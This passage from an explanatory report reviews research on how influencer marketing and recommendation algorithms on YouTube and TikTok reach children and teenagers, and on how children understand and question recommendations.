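Apps were the most common product, appearing in 28% of the videos, while 11% promoted a creator's own community and 3% promoted toys. The low figure for toys is weak evidence of what a five-year-old sees, because Bertaglia and colleagues picked channels likely to reach teenagers, mainly by removing those clearly meant for adults.

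The competition tested how well software could sort these promotions. Each of the 21 entries could identify the type of offer, the product category and possible legal problems, such as a misleading claim or a poor disclosure. The scoring penalised both missed and wrong labels, counted rare categories as heavily as common ones, and gave 1 for a perfect result. The best average score was 0.735. The best score for product categories was 0.824, compared with 0.653 for legal problems. Reading the web page linked under a video helped systems identify the product but did little to help them identify legal problems.

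The lower score is partly due to unreliable reference labels. When a second AI model labelled 504 of the videos, it agreed with the first on the full set of legal problems for only 44.4% of them. Software can already help a regulator identify what creators are selling to teenagers, but people still need to judge whether a teenager would understand the disclosure.

Solarova and colleagues measured what TikTok's recommender delivered. In December 2025, they ran pairs of automated accounts in Germany, with one account in each pair registered as 16 or 17 years old and the other as 20 or 21. Each pair spent a day signalling an interest by searching for matching videos, watching them to the end, liking them and saving them. The accounts then used TikTok for an hour a day over ten days. An AI model classified the videos, and its labels for the type of advertising matched those of human checkers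 in about nine cases out of ten.

| Account | Videos seen | Share that was advertising | Advertisements bought from TikTok | Promotions by creators or brands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, age 16 | 651 | 26% | 21 | 148 |
| Beauty, age 21 | 1,088 | 23% | 6 | 240 |
| Fitness, age 17 | 876 | 5% | 0 | 45 |
| Fitness, age 20 | 2,341 | 23% | 301 | 233 |
| Gaming, age 16 | 868 | 6% | 7 | 44 |
| Gaming, age 21 | 1,271 | 24% | 208 | 93 |

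The teenage accounts for fitness and gaming received much less advertising than the adult ones, mainly because TikTok showed them few bought advertisements. The teenage beauty account was an exception, with 140 unlabelled promotions in ten hours, or about one every four minutes.

Across the three teenage accounts, creators and brands had labelled only 14 of 237 promotions, so 94% had no label. If we use that rate in the earlier calculation, the chance that an unlabelled product video is advertising rises from 16% to 29%. That is almost the same as the 30% a child could have assumed without looking for a label, so on feeds like these, teenagers can learn almost nothing from a missing label.

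The promotions also closely matched the accounts' interests. Solarova and colleagues measured the match by subtracting a baseline from the share of promotions on the account's topic. For the teenage beauty account, 91.9% of creator and brand promotions were about beauty, compared with 5.6% for teenage accounts with other interests, a difference of 86.3 percentage points. The largest difference among the adult accounts for advertisements bought from TikTok was 16.4 points.

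Solarova and colleagues call this profiling, and say it was five to eight times stronger than in the advertisements adults saw. This comparison doesn't show that the recommender gave promotions special treatment, because a recommender that fills a feed with beauty videos will also bring in the promotions inside them, even if it doesn't take into account whether a video is commercial. To show special treatment, the researchers would have needed to compare the promotions with the unsponsored videos in the same feed. The result for the teenager is much the same either way, because the recommender delivers promotions that fit her interests without anyone having to buy an advertisement.

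The audit used only one account for each combination of age and interest, and none was registered as younger than 16. The differences it found in labelling are too large to dismiss, but the exact percentages could change with other accounts.

### Reaching children by choosing the video

An advertiser on YouTube can reach children without knowing anything about them. Google does not let advertisers select people under 18, and EU law now bars platforms from using profiles of minors to show them advertisements. But advertisers can choose the videos or channels where their advertisements appear, which is called placement-based advertising. An advertiser who wants to reach preschoolers can choose episodes of *Peppa Pig*. The recommender helps gather that audience by suggesting those episodes to young viewers.

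In *Marketing to Children Through Online Targeted Advertising*, Medjkoune, Goga and Senechal (2023) tested whether advertisers could target children's videos. Between September and November 2022, they ran seven campaigns with children's videos among the placements, using harmless clips such as a walk among trees as advertisements. Google approved all seven. One campaign targeted only three videos, which were also on YouTube Kids, and all 450 showings of the advertisement appeared on them.

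They also checked whether other advertisers did this. In spring 2022, they used six browser profiles to watch 620 videos and recorded the explanation that Google gives for each advertisement. On the children's videos, 7% of the advertisements had the explanation "The video you are watching", which indicates placement. The researchers treat this as an upper limit, because they couldn't rule out other uses of that explanation. But the figure could also be too low. When they placed their own advertisement on videos that had a link to YouTube Kids, Google explained only that the advertisement was not personalised. About two-thirds of the advertisements on the children's videos had that explanation, and some of those may have been placements too.

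Four of the campaigns combined chosen videos with chosen interests, such as shopping or sport, and Google's statistics showed that both choices had been applied. Medjkoune and colleagues took this as evidence that Google used viewers' profiles on children's videos. In 2023 Google rejected a similar accusation from Adalytics, an advertising research firm, stating in *Ads serving and reporting on YouTube channels with made for kids content* that an interest label on a "made for kids" video comes from the video's content, not from the viewer's history. That could explain the researchers' results, but the statistics available to advertisers can't confirm it because they don't separate labels based on content from those based on viewing history. Both sides accept that advertisements can be placed on children's videos based on the videos' content.

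The experiments took place before the EU's ban on profiling minors for advertising came into effect, so they don't show what Google's systems would accept today. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a legal analysis, concludes that under the ban platforms can probably still choose advertisements for minors by context, such as horse-related advertisements beside horse-related content. As of August 2026, Google's policy for "made for kids" videos bars personalised advertisements, outside trackers and advertisements for products such as cosmetics and loot boxes, but it doesn't bar advertisers from choosing which videos their advertisements appear with.

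Medjkoune and colleagues also contrast online video with television, where adults can see which advertisements run during a children's programme. An advertisement placed on a single cartoon may reach only the children who watch that cartoon, so a misleading one could run for some time before any adult saw it.

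## Why children trust creators they know

Children who watch the same YouTuber every day and hear about the YouTuber's holidays and family arguments may come to feel that they know that person. This one-sided feeling is called a parasocial relationship. *Disclosing Influencer Marketing on YouTube to Children* (Boerman and van Reijmersdal, 2020) distinguishes it from parasocial interaction, the feeling during a single video that the creator is talking to you. A parasocial relationship takes many videos to develop and continues when the child isn't watching.

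These relationships are common. *Tweens' Wishful Identification and Parasocial Relationships With YouTubers* (Tolbert and Drogos, 2019) surveyed 161 children aged 9 to 12 in the southern United States. It found that 92% had a favourite YouTuber, and the children named 98 different people. Their relationships averaged 3.8 for strength on a scale from 1 to 5, although one of the scale's statements was "I like my favorite YouTuber", which is easy to agree with. Children reported stronger relationships if they spent more time on YouTube, thought the YouTuber was like them or found the YouTuber funny.

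About a third of the children left a comment for a YouTuber in an average week, but only 12% said they had ever received a reply to one, and 6% had received a reply to a private message. Children who got private replies tended to have stronger relationships with YouTubers, but most of the others had formed relationships without any reply.

### What children get from following a creator

Coates, Hardman and colleagues held six focus groups in May 2019 for *It's Just Addictive People That Make Addictive Videos* (2020). The participants were 24 children aged 10 and 11 from schools in Liverpool. Each group had two boys and two girls, and all the children had watched YouTubers.

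Many children watched to fill time or cheer themselves up. One boy was about to get a new game and watched YouTubers play it to see how it worked. Others enjoyed seeing things they could not afford or their parents would not allow. An 11-year-old boy looked up to a YouTuber who shared his interest in dinosaurs. "Lots of people think it's weird that I like dinosaurs," he said, but the YouTuber was positive about it. A small minority thought watching strangers talk about themselves was a waste of time.

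Young adolescents gave similar reasons in interviews for *The Benefits and Challenges of the Parental Monitoring of YouTube* (2025). Linda, 12, said YouTubers might have the same concerns as their viewers and could show them how to fix a problem. Jack, also 12, liked watching people who were really good at Fortnite.

These benefits don't depend on the YouTuber knowing the child exists. One ten-year-old in Liverpool had never heard back from his favourite YouTuber but still considered him a friend, and said writing to him was like "sending a text to your best friend". Another asked a YouTuber for technical help and got no answer, which he found "so sad".

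### Four meanings of trust

A child can "trust" a YouTuber in several ways, all different from trusting YouTube itself. The child might like the YouTuber, believe what they say, expect their next video to be safe to watch, or accept their advice about what to buy.

A child can like a creator very much without trusting him. A nine-year-old boy might watch the same gamer every afternoon and think he is the funniest person alive, but know that he exaggerates and not believe he really stayed awake for three days. The boy might keep a hand over the screen when a new video starts, because the gamer sometimes plays horror games, and have no interest in the gamer's energy drink, which his brother says is disgusting. His sister might trust the advice of a reviewer she finds dull and buy a controller because of it.

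Older children can explain why they believe a creator. Amira, the 15-year-old in Ofcom's interviews who gave up TikTok, trusts the YouTuber HopeScope's product reviews because HopeScope says so when she dislikes something. This is a sensible test, but a reviewer can be frank about a lipstick she bought herself and kinder to a company that pays her. Her honesty about the lipstick will make viewers more likely to believe what she says about the company. HopeScope often promotes a live shopping platform, Whatnot, alongside her reviews.

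Niamh, 16, is more cautious. She pointed out that people who receive free products want more of them, so they praise what they get. But she trusts creators who became famous for honest reviews, such as the make-up artist Mikayla Nogueira. A reviewer with that reputation could damage it by being dishonest, but only if viewers can tell.

Children may trust a YouTuber's recommendation even when they know that a company paid for it. *What Is Influencer Marketing and How Does It Target Children?* (De Veirman, Hudders and Nelson, 2019) describes a general tendency to take people's behaviour as a sign of what they really think. A child may assume that a YouTuber who disliked the product would have refused to promote it.

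### "You might know the person"

The Liverpool focus groups were mainly about food marketing. Coates and colleagues showed the children six minutes of a video in which the YouTuber Alfie Deyes, his girlfriend Zoe Sugg and his family celebrated "World Nutella Day". They cooked with Nutella, showed off a seat shaped like a Nutella jar and invited viewers to enter a competition. The label "#ad" was on screen for ten seconds. The researcher then used stills from the video to ask about particular techniques.

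Most of the children understood what Nutella was paying for, and many doubted that Deyes meant what he said. One boy said Deyes was doing it "because he's paid to". The children became less suspicious when the researcher asked how they would feel if their favourite YouTuber promoted Nutella. "The girl I watch always gives her honest opinion," said an 11-year-old. They also tended to think their favourites made videos because they loved it, while less familiar YouTubers did it for the money.

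Coates and colleagues concluded that familiarity affected the children's attitudes more than anything else. They also reported that children thought this kind of marketing worked because YouTubers are not "strangers". A ten-year-old girl said that "you might know the person on YouTube", but you don't know who is behind ordinary advertisements. Some children disagreed. One boy thought that even a random stranger would try Nutella if he told them about it, and another said that viewers who hated Deyes might start hating Nutella too.

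The children compared a video they had just watched with one they had to imagine, and they knew before watching the Nutella video that it was marketing. Most had heard of Deyes, but none said they watched him regularly. Some may also have chosen their favourites because those YouTubers seemed honest, in which case trust came before familiarity. A better test would show children the same promotion by a favourite YouTuber and by someone they didn't know.

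### Can children resist?

Some of the children thought the Nutella video would work on other people. "I couldn't really care less," said an 11-year-old boy, who imagined someone else thinking "my favourite YouTuber said this, so I need to do it". Others felt the effect themselves, including a boy whose mouth was watering. One girl's trick for food videos was to eat an apple very slowly while she watched.

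*Social Media Influencer Marketing and Children's Food Intake* (Coates, Hardman and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study by the same researchers, measured what children ate after seeing such marketing. The researchers showed 176 children aged 9 to 11 mock Instagram profiles of two popular YouTubers. They randomly assigned each child to see the YouTubers with unhealthy snacks, healthy snacks or products that weren't food. The children could then eat as much as they liked from a selection of snacks. Those who had seen unhealthy snacks ate 26% more than those who had seen no food, averaging 448 kilocalories compared with 357. Pictures of healthy snacks made no clear difference.

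*The effect of influencer marketing of food and a "protective" advertising disclosure* (Coates, Hardman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a disclosure would protect children from the influence of food marketing. The researchers showed 151 children a YouTube video promoting either an unhealthy snack, with or without a disclosure, or a product that wasn't food. Both groups that saw the snack ate more of it than of a rival brand. Children who saw the disclosure ate 41% more of the promoted snack than those who saw no food marketing, while children who saw the snack without a disclosure did not clearly differ from those who saw no food marketing. There was no sign that the disclosure protected the children, but this doesn't prove that it increased eating, because two groups can fall on either side of a statistical threshold without differing much from each other.

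*Food marketing, eating and health outcomes in children and adults*, a 2025 systematic review, rated one of these trials as having a low risk of bias and the other as raising some concerns. The two trials together are good evidence against the idea that children of this age are generally unaffected. The boy who couldn't care less about Nutella might still be right about himself, since the trials measured averages in other children.

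The Instagram trial's results are weaker evidence about familiarity because most of the children did not report having seen the two YouTubers before, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Social media marketing increases children's consumption of unhealthy but not healthy snacks*. The pictures therefore affected children who had no relationship with the YouTubers. A favourite YouTuber might have had a larger effect, but the trial did not test this.

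Promotion by a popular influencer does not always work, either. In *The Effect of the Promotion of Vegetables by a Social Influencer*, Folkvord and de Bruijne (2020) showed some of their 132 participants, aged 13 to 16, an Instagram post in which a very popular influencer promoted red peppers. Those who saw the post ate no more vegetables than the others.

### When children know about the payment

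Boerman and van Reijmersdal tested whether a parasocial relationship changes the effect of a disclosure. At three Dutch schools, 112 children aged 8 to 12 watched a three-and-a-half-minute video by Enzo Knol, a YouTuber with more than two million followers. In it, Knol cooked fish sticks with his girlfriend, talked about how healthy the fish sticks were and named the brand three times. For about half the children, chosen at random, the video began with ten seconds of white text on a black screen stating that the brand was paying Knol to advertise.

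The children then answered questions, mostly on six-point scales. The researchers asked whether the video contained advertising, whether it was meant to sell fish sticks or make people like them, what the children thought of the brand and the video, and whether they wanted the fish sticks for dinner that day. To measure the children's relationship with Knol, the researchers asked whether they wanted to be like him, do the same things as him and meet him, and whether they would be sorry if he stopped making videos.

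Only 48% of the children who saw the disclosure text could say afterwards what it was about. Those who could were much better at recognising the advertising than children who saw no disclosure, scoring 5.1 out of 6 compared with 3.6, and they understood the video's purpose better. But the two groups liked the brand and the video about equally, with brand scores of 4.46 and 4.45.

The relationship made a difference when Boerman and van Reijmersdal looked at one route by which the disclosure might work. They estimated how far it helped children understand that the video was meant to sell something, and how far this understanding went with a lower opinion of the brand. Multiplying the two gives the effect along that route. It depended on the child's relationship score, and the published estimates fit a straight line:

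change in opinion of the brand ≈ 0.38 × relationship score − 1.58

For a child with a weak relationship (a score of 1.55), this gives a fall of 0.99 points. The fall is 0.63 at a middling score of 2.5. At a score of 4 it is only 0.06, which could easily be chance. Children who felt close to Knol could understand that he was selling something without thinking less of what he sold.

Children who understood the selling purpose, however, tended to want fish sticks for dinner less, and the researchers found no sign that a strong relationship with the YouTuber prevented this. A child can apparently keep a good opinion of a favourite YouTuber's sponsor and still want its product less, although a study this small could have missed a moderate effect of the relationship.

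Even a "strong" relationship in this experiment was fairly mild. A score of 4 means answering "yes, maybe" on average, and 60% of the children never or almost never watched Knol, so the experiment provides little evidence about devoted fans. The children who remembered the disclosure may already have been more attentive, but the same pattern appeared, though weaker, when the researchers included everyone who had seen it. For children who believe that advertising always has a label, noticing one can correct a mistake about a video, but it may not change how they feel about the person in it.

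### How familiarity becomes exposure

A recommender can act on a child's attachment to a creator without measuring affection, because the attachment affects what the child clicks and how long they watch. In the invented ranking example earlier, a familiar gamer's video scored 1.8 and ranked below a strange clip that scored 2.5. If the child were devoted to the gamer, with a 45% chance of staying and eight minutes of viewing, the video's score would double to 3.6 and it would play instead.

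YouTube can also recommend creators who resemble the ones a child already watches. It groups videos partly by who watches them, so a child who follows one gamer is likely to see others with the same audience. A child who has watched a hundred of the first gamer's videos can reasonably expect the next one to be all right. An unfamiliar gamer who plays the same game and makes similar preview images may swear far more, and the child has no experience of their videos to go on.

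The evidence for each step varies:

| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Children who feel closer to a video blogger watch for longer | A survey of 10-to-13-year-olds, reviewed by De Veirman and colleagues | Demonstrated as a correlation |
| Recommenders use viewing history to choose videos | YouTube's own descriptions and its engineers' papers | Demonstrated |
| A child's favourite creator therefore appears more often | Follows from the design; none of these studies measured it | Inferred |
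| More viewing strengthens the relationship | A correlation in Tolbert and Drogos' survey, which could run the other way | Inferred |
| Children extend their trust to lookalike creators | No direct test | Inferred |

If the inferred steps are correct, most of the sponsored content children see will come from the creators they suspect least. Coates and colleagues considered this inevitable, because children watch their favourites most. It would happen to some extent even without a recommender, since children can search for a YouTuber or subscribe to their channel.

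Accepting a product recommendation can also lead to more of them. Niamh told Ofcom that when she saves products she likes on TikTok, more videos about them tend to appear in her feed, which she finds useful. She thought she saw one or two advertisements from brands a day, but researchers counted seven in a three-minute recording of her screen, along with two videos of influencers showing things they had bought.

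### What earns a child influencer views

Creators also adapt to what attracts viewers. In their 2026 audit of child influencers, Wei and colleagues sampled 5,051 videos from 79 YouTube channels. For the channels centred on a child, they compared each video's views with those of other videos on the same channel, because a famous family gets more views whatever it posts. They looked for product promotion, which brought no extra views, and for five features they regard as signs that a child may be under pressure to perform.

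| Feature | What it means | Views compared with the channel's other videos |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional bait | A title or preview image that exaggerates shock, fear or distress | +66% |
| Performance | Scripted or staged activity for the camera | +56% |
| Loss of privacy | Private, vulnerable or medical moments | +40% |
| Conflict | Manufactured drama | +40% |
| Challenge | A contest or dare | +21%, which could be chance |

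Many videos have several of these features. When Wei and colleagues separated their effects, emotional bait was associated with 84% more views and performance with only 23% more. Much of the apparent advantage of staged videos may therefore come from the crying or astonished faces that advertise them. The software classified videos mainly by their titles, preview images and descriptions, so it could have labeled a calm video with a dramatic preview image as distressing.

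The audit measured views from people of all ages, so it can't separate what children like from what the recommender showed them. It does suggest why a family might film a child's hospital visit even without a sponsor. Such private moments may also make viewers feel closer to the child, which would help a sponsor later, but Wei and colleagues did not measure that closeness or viewers' purchases.

They also describe a family network that presents its videos as ordinary family life but has 13 channels, more than 300 million subscribers and a production team of 50. The children in Liverpool felt close to YouTubers partly because the YouTubers seemed to live like "normal people". A child watching this family would have trouble judging whether it lives that way, because the crew is off camera.

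## Why children seldom question recommendations

Questioning a recommendation means asking why the platform chose a video, whose interests the choice serves and whether to watch it. This goes further than algorithm awareness, which is only knowing that software selects what appears on the screen. Many of the children who discussed Bertie the koala's unexpected video didn't go that far.

An obvious explanation is that children don't know enough to ask. Research with children points to five possible reasons, and ignorance is only one of them:

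- Children don't know that the platform selects videos for them.
- They know about the selection but think of it as a service.
- They don't see that the platform's interests may differ from their own.
- They can be suspicious of recommenders, but not of what they see in their own feed.
- Most suggestions please them, so nothing prompts a question.

These explanations can't all apply to the same child, because a child who doesn't know that videos are selected for them can't see the selection as a service. They also call for different responses. A lesson on recommenders might help a child who has never heard of them, but it would probably do little for one who understands them and likes the results.

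### What children know about selection

Most school-age children in these studies knew, at least in outline, that YouTube selects videos for them. *I think they somehow make money if you stay with it longer* (Ernst, 2023) describes 26 group discussions with 120 children aged 11 to 13 in the Swiss canton of Zurich. The children looked at real screenshots of YouTube recommendations and discussed where these came from. They mentioned their own viewing, their parents' or siblings' viewing, and things that "YouTube" did. Attributing a strange suggestion to a sibling's viewing is often reasonable, since families share accounts and devices.

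Ernst (2025) reports in *Understanding algorithmic recommendations* that the children in the study had a general awareness of recommenders, could explain something about how they work and were beginning to be critical of them. This is good evidence against the idea that children of 11 and over don't question recommendations because they have never noticed that videos are selected for them.

Younger children know less about how algorithms work. *Children’s sensemaking of algorithms and data flows across YouTube and social media* (Starks and Reich, 2024) reports on nine focus groups in California with 34 children aged 8 to 11 from a mix of social and ethnic backgrounds. The children had several misconceptions about how algorithms work and what data platforms collect. The older ones had more complex and partly accurate theories about how algorithms select what they see.

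In the second half of their YouTube interviews with 48 UK children aged 7 to 13, Wang and colleagues showed each child two short videos about Lola, a ten-year-old who learns what YouTube does with data. The first compared YouTube to a magic pot that needs bottles of elixir to work. The elixir represented data such as the videos people have watched, their searches and their location. The second showed what the magic could do, including recommending videos and choosing advertisements.

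All 48 children knew that YouTube collected their viewing history and searches, but Lola's video had just mentioned both, so this figure may overstate what they knew beforehand. They knew less about how YouTube processed this data. Most thought some kind of machine did it ("a computer", "a robot" or "010101"), and only 11 had some idea that algorithms were involved.

Many of those 11 thought an algorithm follows exact rules that somebody has written. One child suggested that YouTube's algorithm was "set to only give certain contents to certain groups of people". But a recommender that learns from past clicks can show girls and boys different videos without anyone writing a rule to do so. A child who pictures a written rule will look for a person with a bad intention, and may be reassured if there doesn't seem to be one.

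Not knowing that apps select videos is therefore a poor explanation for why most children over about eight seldom question recommendations, although many don't know how the selection works. It could still be the main reason among preschoolers, whom none of these studies included. *Making Sense of Algorithmic Harm with Kids and Teens* (2026), a guide from the UK charity Molly Rose Foundation, suggests that parents of children aged three to six start by asking "Who chose this video?" and discussing whether the family or the app did. This advice is untested, but it is a reasonable place to start with a child who may never have considered that an app can choose videos.

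### Selection as a service

All 48 children in the YouTube interviews were content for YouTube to use their viewing history, because they thought it needed this information to find videos for them. "I don't see how else they could do that," one said. Another thought it was "pretty smart" of YouTube to base recommendations on past viewing and added, "I always get videos I like."

The children were much less happy about sharing their location, age or gender. Wang and colleagues found that they regarded these as personal but mostly did not think of their viewing history that way. One child reasoned that the videos they had watched were "on their platform already". Of the 48 children, 32 thought YouTube owned this kind of data or had a right to it.

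| What the children thought about their data | Children, out of 48 |
|---|---|
| It was fine for YouTube to use their viewing history and searches | 48 |
| YouTube owned data such as viewing history, or had a right to it | 32 |
| They could remove their data from the internet by deleting the apps | 19 |
| YouTube might use the data to make money | 7 |

The children consistently judged requests for information by whether YouTube needed it to do its job. One objected to sharing their location because "I can't really think of how that would help them." This test is close to a principle of European data protection law, that organisations should collect only the data they need. But it makes it hard to object to the collection of a viewing history, because a recommender plainly needs one. Children who use the test also assume that the recommender's job is the one they have in mind.

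Teenagers can apparently see recommendations as a service and still be uneasy about the data collection behind them. MediaSmarts' *Algorithmic Awareness* describes focus groups in which Canadians aged 13 to 17 played a game about artificial intelligence and privacy. They understood and appreciated the benefits of recommendations, but the collection and sharing of data troubled them.

### Whose interests the selection serves

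A platform and a child often both benefit when the child finds a good video. Their interests differ when the child would be better off stopping. YouTube earns money from advertisements, so it can profit from another half-hour of viewing even if the child regrets it.

When the children talked about what YouTube did with their data, most thought that platforms collected it only to offer a better service. Seven of the 48 mentioned making money, and they generally thought it was fair. One called it "a win-win situation", and another said YouTube was doing a good job and should earn something.

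Wang and colleagues considered the seven children's understanding limited, but some of the children gave a fair summary of how a platform funded by advertising works. One explained that better service would bring more users "or longer watch time", and that this would bring in money. Another said that YouTube could show sponsors how many people used the site, and companies would then pay for more advertisements. The children didn't go on to ask whether longer watch time was good for them.

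More children mentioned money when the interviews turned to the companies. Towards the end, 45 of the 48 children doubted that YouTube and similar services would change how the services used data, and 37 thought this was because companies care more about money. Seven children had mentioned money earlier, when explaining what their data was for, so at least 30 of the 37 had not.

Most of the children knew that YouTube had interests of its own, but they didn't mention this when explaining recommendations. They may have thought of YouTube in two separate ways, as a helpful tool that finds videos and as a business trying to make money. The interview may also have made them more cynical, since by then they had spent most of an hour on data and had heard some unflattering examples. A child can also say that companies only care about money, as adults often do, without connecting this to the video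 that comes next.

Ernst found that some of the Swiss children, in several groups, did link their own time and attention to the platform's business. The title of his paper is a line about making money "if you stay with it longer". The children discussed both regulation and taking responsibility for their own viewing. They were older on average than those in the UK interviews, and in a group one child can raise a point that the others would not have thought of. Their discussions still show that 11-to-13-year-olds can work out the conflict of interest for themselves, at least when someone gives them time to talk about it.

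Children may find a platform's aims hard to notice because they overlap so much with their own. The *Children's Data Lives Report 2025* (2025), published by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says platform features often prioritise access and sustained engagement, and that these frequently work in tandem with children's own reasons for joining and staying. A boy who wants another football video and gets one has no sign that YouTube also wanted him to keep watching.

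### Invented cases and their own feeds

Children can be sharply critical of recommenders when the example isn't about them. Wang and colleagues described two invented cases. In one, YouTube sent children advertisements for things at different prices. In the other, girls got advertisements for Barbie dolls and make-up, while boys got advertisements for science books and robotic toys.

The children objected strongly. "Don't make assumptions about me!" said one, who thought the pricing implied that some people should spend more than others. Another pointed out that guesses based on gender could be wrong. Several complained that YouTube was spying, or compared it to someone who enters a house and takes things without the owner knowing. They also thought YouTube learned more from them than they gained from the videos.

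When the researchers asked about the children's own use of YouTube, much of this criticism disappeared. Many didn't think YouTube was making such guesses about them, or had never considered it. One child had called the exchange "just unfair" because the videos might not be useful, while YouTube benefited from what it learned. When asked about their own experience, the same child said, "To be honest, I don't really care," and did not expect it to influence them.

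This is the clearest evidence that children can question recommendations but don't do so on their own, though there are three reasons to be careful with it.

The invented cases let the children compare what different people are shown, which they can't normally do. A girl who gets make-up advertisements doesn't know that her brother is getting robots, and without that comparison she has no obvious reason to think the make-up is unfair. Internet Matters' *How recommendation algorithms shape what your child sees online* tells parents that two children using the same app may have completely different experiences. One child told the researchers that they didn't "really see any stereotypical content". The child might have failed to think critically, or might have accurately described what one person can see from one account.

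The cases were also about advertisements and were designed to be unfair. Most of what children see on their own YouTube is ordinary videos, many of which they looked for, and a Minecraft video gives them less reason to object than a higher price does. A fairer test would show two groups of children the same list of recommendations, but tell one group it came from their own account and the other that it came from a stranger's. If the second group asked more questions, ownership would be the likely reason.

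Finally, people of all ages tend to think that they are harder to influence than others. Some of the Liverpool children, for example, thought a Nutella video would influence other people. The YouTube interviews contain a milder example. When a user starts typing a search, YouTube suggests ways to finish it. Of the 48 children, 17 thought these suggestions could influence what they searched for, but 41 said they could decide for themselves. At least ten children must have said both, which is a reasonable position.

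Children who had seen their family's data used in real life were more wary. One said their parents had been planning to refurbish the house and had perhaps searched online. Agencies then began to phone, asking whether the family wanted to rent it out. The child found this "really creepy" and definitely didn't want YouTube to know about them. The family was guessing that the searches had led to the calls, but the experience made the child feel that their own personal data could be used.

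### When nothing seems wrong

People often look for an explanation when something surprises or annoys them. Recommendations rarely did either to the children in the YouTube interviews, most of whom were happy with the site. Nearly all the children knew what advertisements were, though, and generally disliked them for being uninteresting, useless or impossible to skip. Advertisements make children wait for the video they want, which a good recommendation provides.

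Children in the Swiss groups enjoyed recommendations that matched their interests and disliked those that didn't. Some responded by asking for better personalisation. They were criticising the recommender, but as a service that had made a mistake and needed to learn more about them. A child may therefore be disappointed by a recommendation without asking what YouTube was trying to achieve by making it.

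None of these studies varied the quality of recommendations to see whether worse ones led to more questions. What the children said fits the idea that satisfaction keeps them from asking, but they might not have asked even if they had been dissatisfied. A study in which teenagers looked at maps of their own viewing provides some evidence that surprises do prompt questions.

### What happens when children learn how recommenders work

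If children don't question recommendations mainly because they don't know how recommenders work, teaching them should lead them to question their own feeds, and perhaps to choose different videos or stop sooner. If they learned a great deal but kept watching as before, there would have to be another explanation.

A Finnish project shows that the first step is possible. *Classroom Activities and New Classroom Apps for Enhancing Children's Understanding* (Vartiainen, Pope and colleagues, 2024) describes two workshops, totalling about four hours, for 209 pupils aged 11 to 15. In the first workshop, pairs of pupils played a game in which they built a profile of a mystery person from clues about that person's social media activity, such as music, searches and shared locations.

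The second workshop used Somekone, an Instagram-like app with an endless feed of pictures. One pupil in each pair scrolled while the other watched on a second device as the app recorded every like, comment and pause. The app gave each picture an engagement score, estimated which topics the user liked, and showed the five pictures it would recommend next. The classroom screen showed how the app grouped people with similar profiles and how one person's activity changed what others saw.

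The pupils answered questions about Jarmo, a fictional person who uses Instagram every day, before the workshops and about a week afterwards. The table shows the share of answers the researchers put in their most advanced category.

| What the pupils had to explain | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| How Instagram works out what Jarmo is like | 9.8% | 30.9% |
| How other users affect Jarmo's recommendations | 2.7% | 16.2% |
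| How Instagram gets Jarmo to spend more time on it | 0.5% | 9.4% |

Some later answers were very good. One pupil explained that Jarmo might see dogs because he likes cats, and other people who like cats have also liked dogs. Another suggested that Instagram could show Jarmo things he hates so that he would comment on them. The share of answers about other users that were blank, irrelevant or wrong fell from 57% to 36%. This is a useful improvement, but more than a third of the pupils still could not answer.

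The pupils also grew more confident, with the share who agreed that they knew how recommendation works rising from 52% to 80%. Far fewer, 16%, gave an advanced explanation of how other users affect recommendations, although pupils usually wrote only a sentence or two and may have known more. The share who recognised that platforms try to maximise use rose from 65% to 87%. The starting figure suggests that most of these pupils already knew this, but the same classes had taken part in an earlier round of teaching in 2023, so they weren't typical beginners.

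The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from answering the same questions twice. A bigger problem for the argument about ignorance is that Vartiainen and colleagues did not measure what the pupils watched or whether they questioned their own recommendations. The written test was about Jarmo, and the UK interviews suggest that children can be perceptive about an invented person without applying the same thinking to themselves. The test therefore can't show whether the workshops taught the pupils to apply it to themselves.

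Kondo, Dunnell and colleagues tested Algorithmic Mirror, a tool that shows teenagers their own viewing, with 27 participants aged 12 to 16 (*Interactive visualizations for adolescents to understand and challenge algorithmic profiling*, 2026). Sixteen of them lived in Japan. Each participant requested their viewing history from YouTube, TikTok or Netflix and uploaded it to the tool. The histories ranged from 100 to 60,000 videos, and some went back five years or more.

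The tool turned each history into a map in a few steps:

1. It collected a title, caption or transcript for each video, and a language model wrote a short summary.
2. Another model converted each summary into a long list of numbers, so that videos on similar subjects got similar numbers.
3. The tool reduced these lists to positions on a flat map, where each video was a dot and similar videos formed clusters.
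4. It labelled the clusters with topics, making the most common topics the most prominent, and added a timeline that showed how the clusters changed.

The participants explored their maps for about 40 minutes while thinking aloud, and then answered questions. Most already knew that platforms used their past viewing to recommend videos, and some knew that companies wanted them to spend more time on the apps. But they had hardly thought about how long platforms kept their data. Some found records of videos they had watched when they were four or five years old.

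The participants asked questions when something on their maps surprised them. A 12-year-old who likes music but not the piano found a piano cluster and guessed that "maybe they thought that I would like piano". A 14-year-old wondered why there was so much about "writing assistance", and worked out that YouTube might have saved advertisements for Grammarly, a writing tool, as part of the history. Several participants couldn't remember watching many of the videos. If the maps had contained only what they expected, they would have had little reason to think about why something had appeared or what a platform might conclude from it.

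Almost all the children said they were more aware of how much data platforms collect, and most better understood how their viewing led to recommendations. Some were frightened or felt watched. Most found the power of the inferences exciting or "cool", even though many disliked the data collection. A few understood the system well and were happy with it, including a 14-year-old who wanted nothing changed because "everything is like right though". Another wanted Netflix to use their YouTube viewing, because they kept seeing clips from shows they couldn't identify.

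These contented teenagers had seen an unusually vivid picture of what software could learn about them, and they decided that the recommendations were worth it. There were only a few of them, and they had just spent an enjoyable hour with a clever tool, but they show that a person can understand a recommender fairly well and still accept what it offers without becoming critical of it.

Kondo and colleagues recorded immediate reactions and stated intentions in a single session, with no comparison group, and did not measure whether anyone watched differently afterwards. The map came from the researchers' own software, so it showed what a platform could infer from a viewing history rather than what YouTube or TikTok had inferred. Participants sometimes treated it as the platform's view of them, and one called it what "the algorithm thinks I am".

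The two projects show that teaching can improve children's explanations and that personal data can prompt reflection. They can't show whether ignorance is why children don't question recommendations, because neither observed how the children used their own feeds afterwards. Researchers could test this by teaching half of a group of classes, chosen at random, and comparing what pupils in both halves watched over the next few months. They could count how often pupils searched instead of taking a suggestion, told the platform they weren't interested in a video, or stopped when they had planned to.

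### Are children too trusting?

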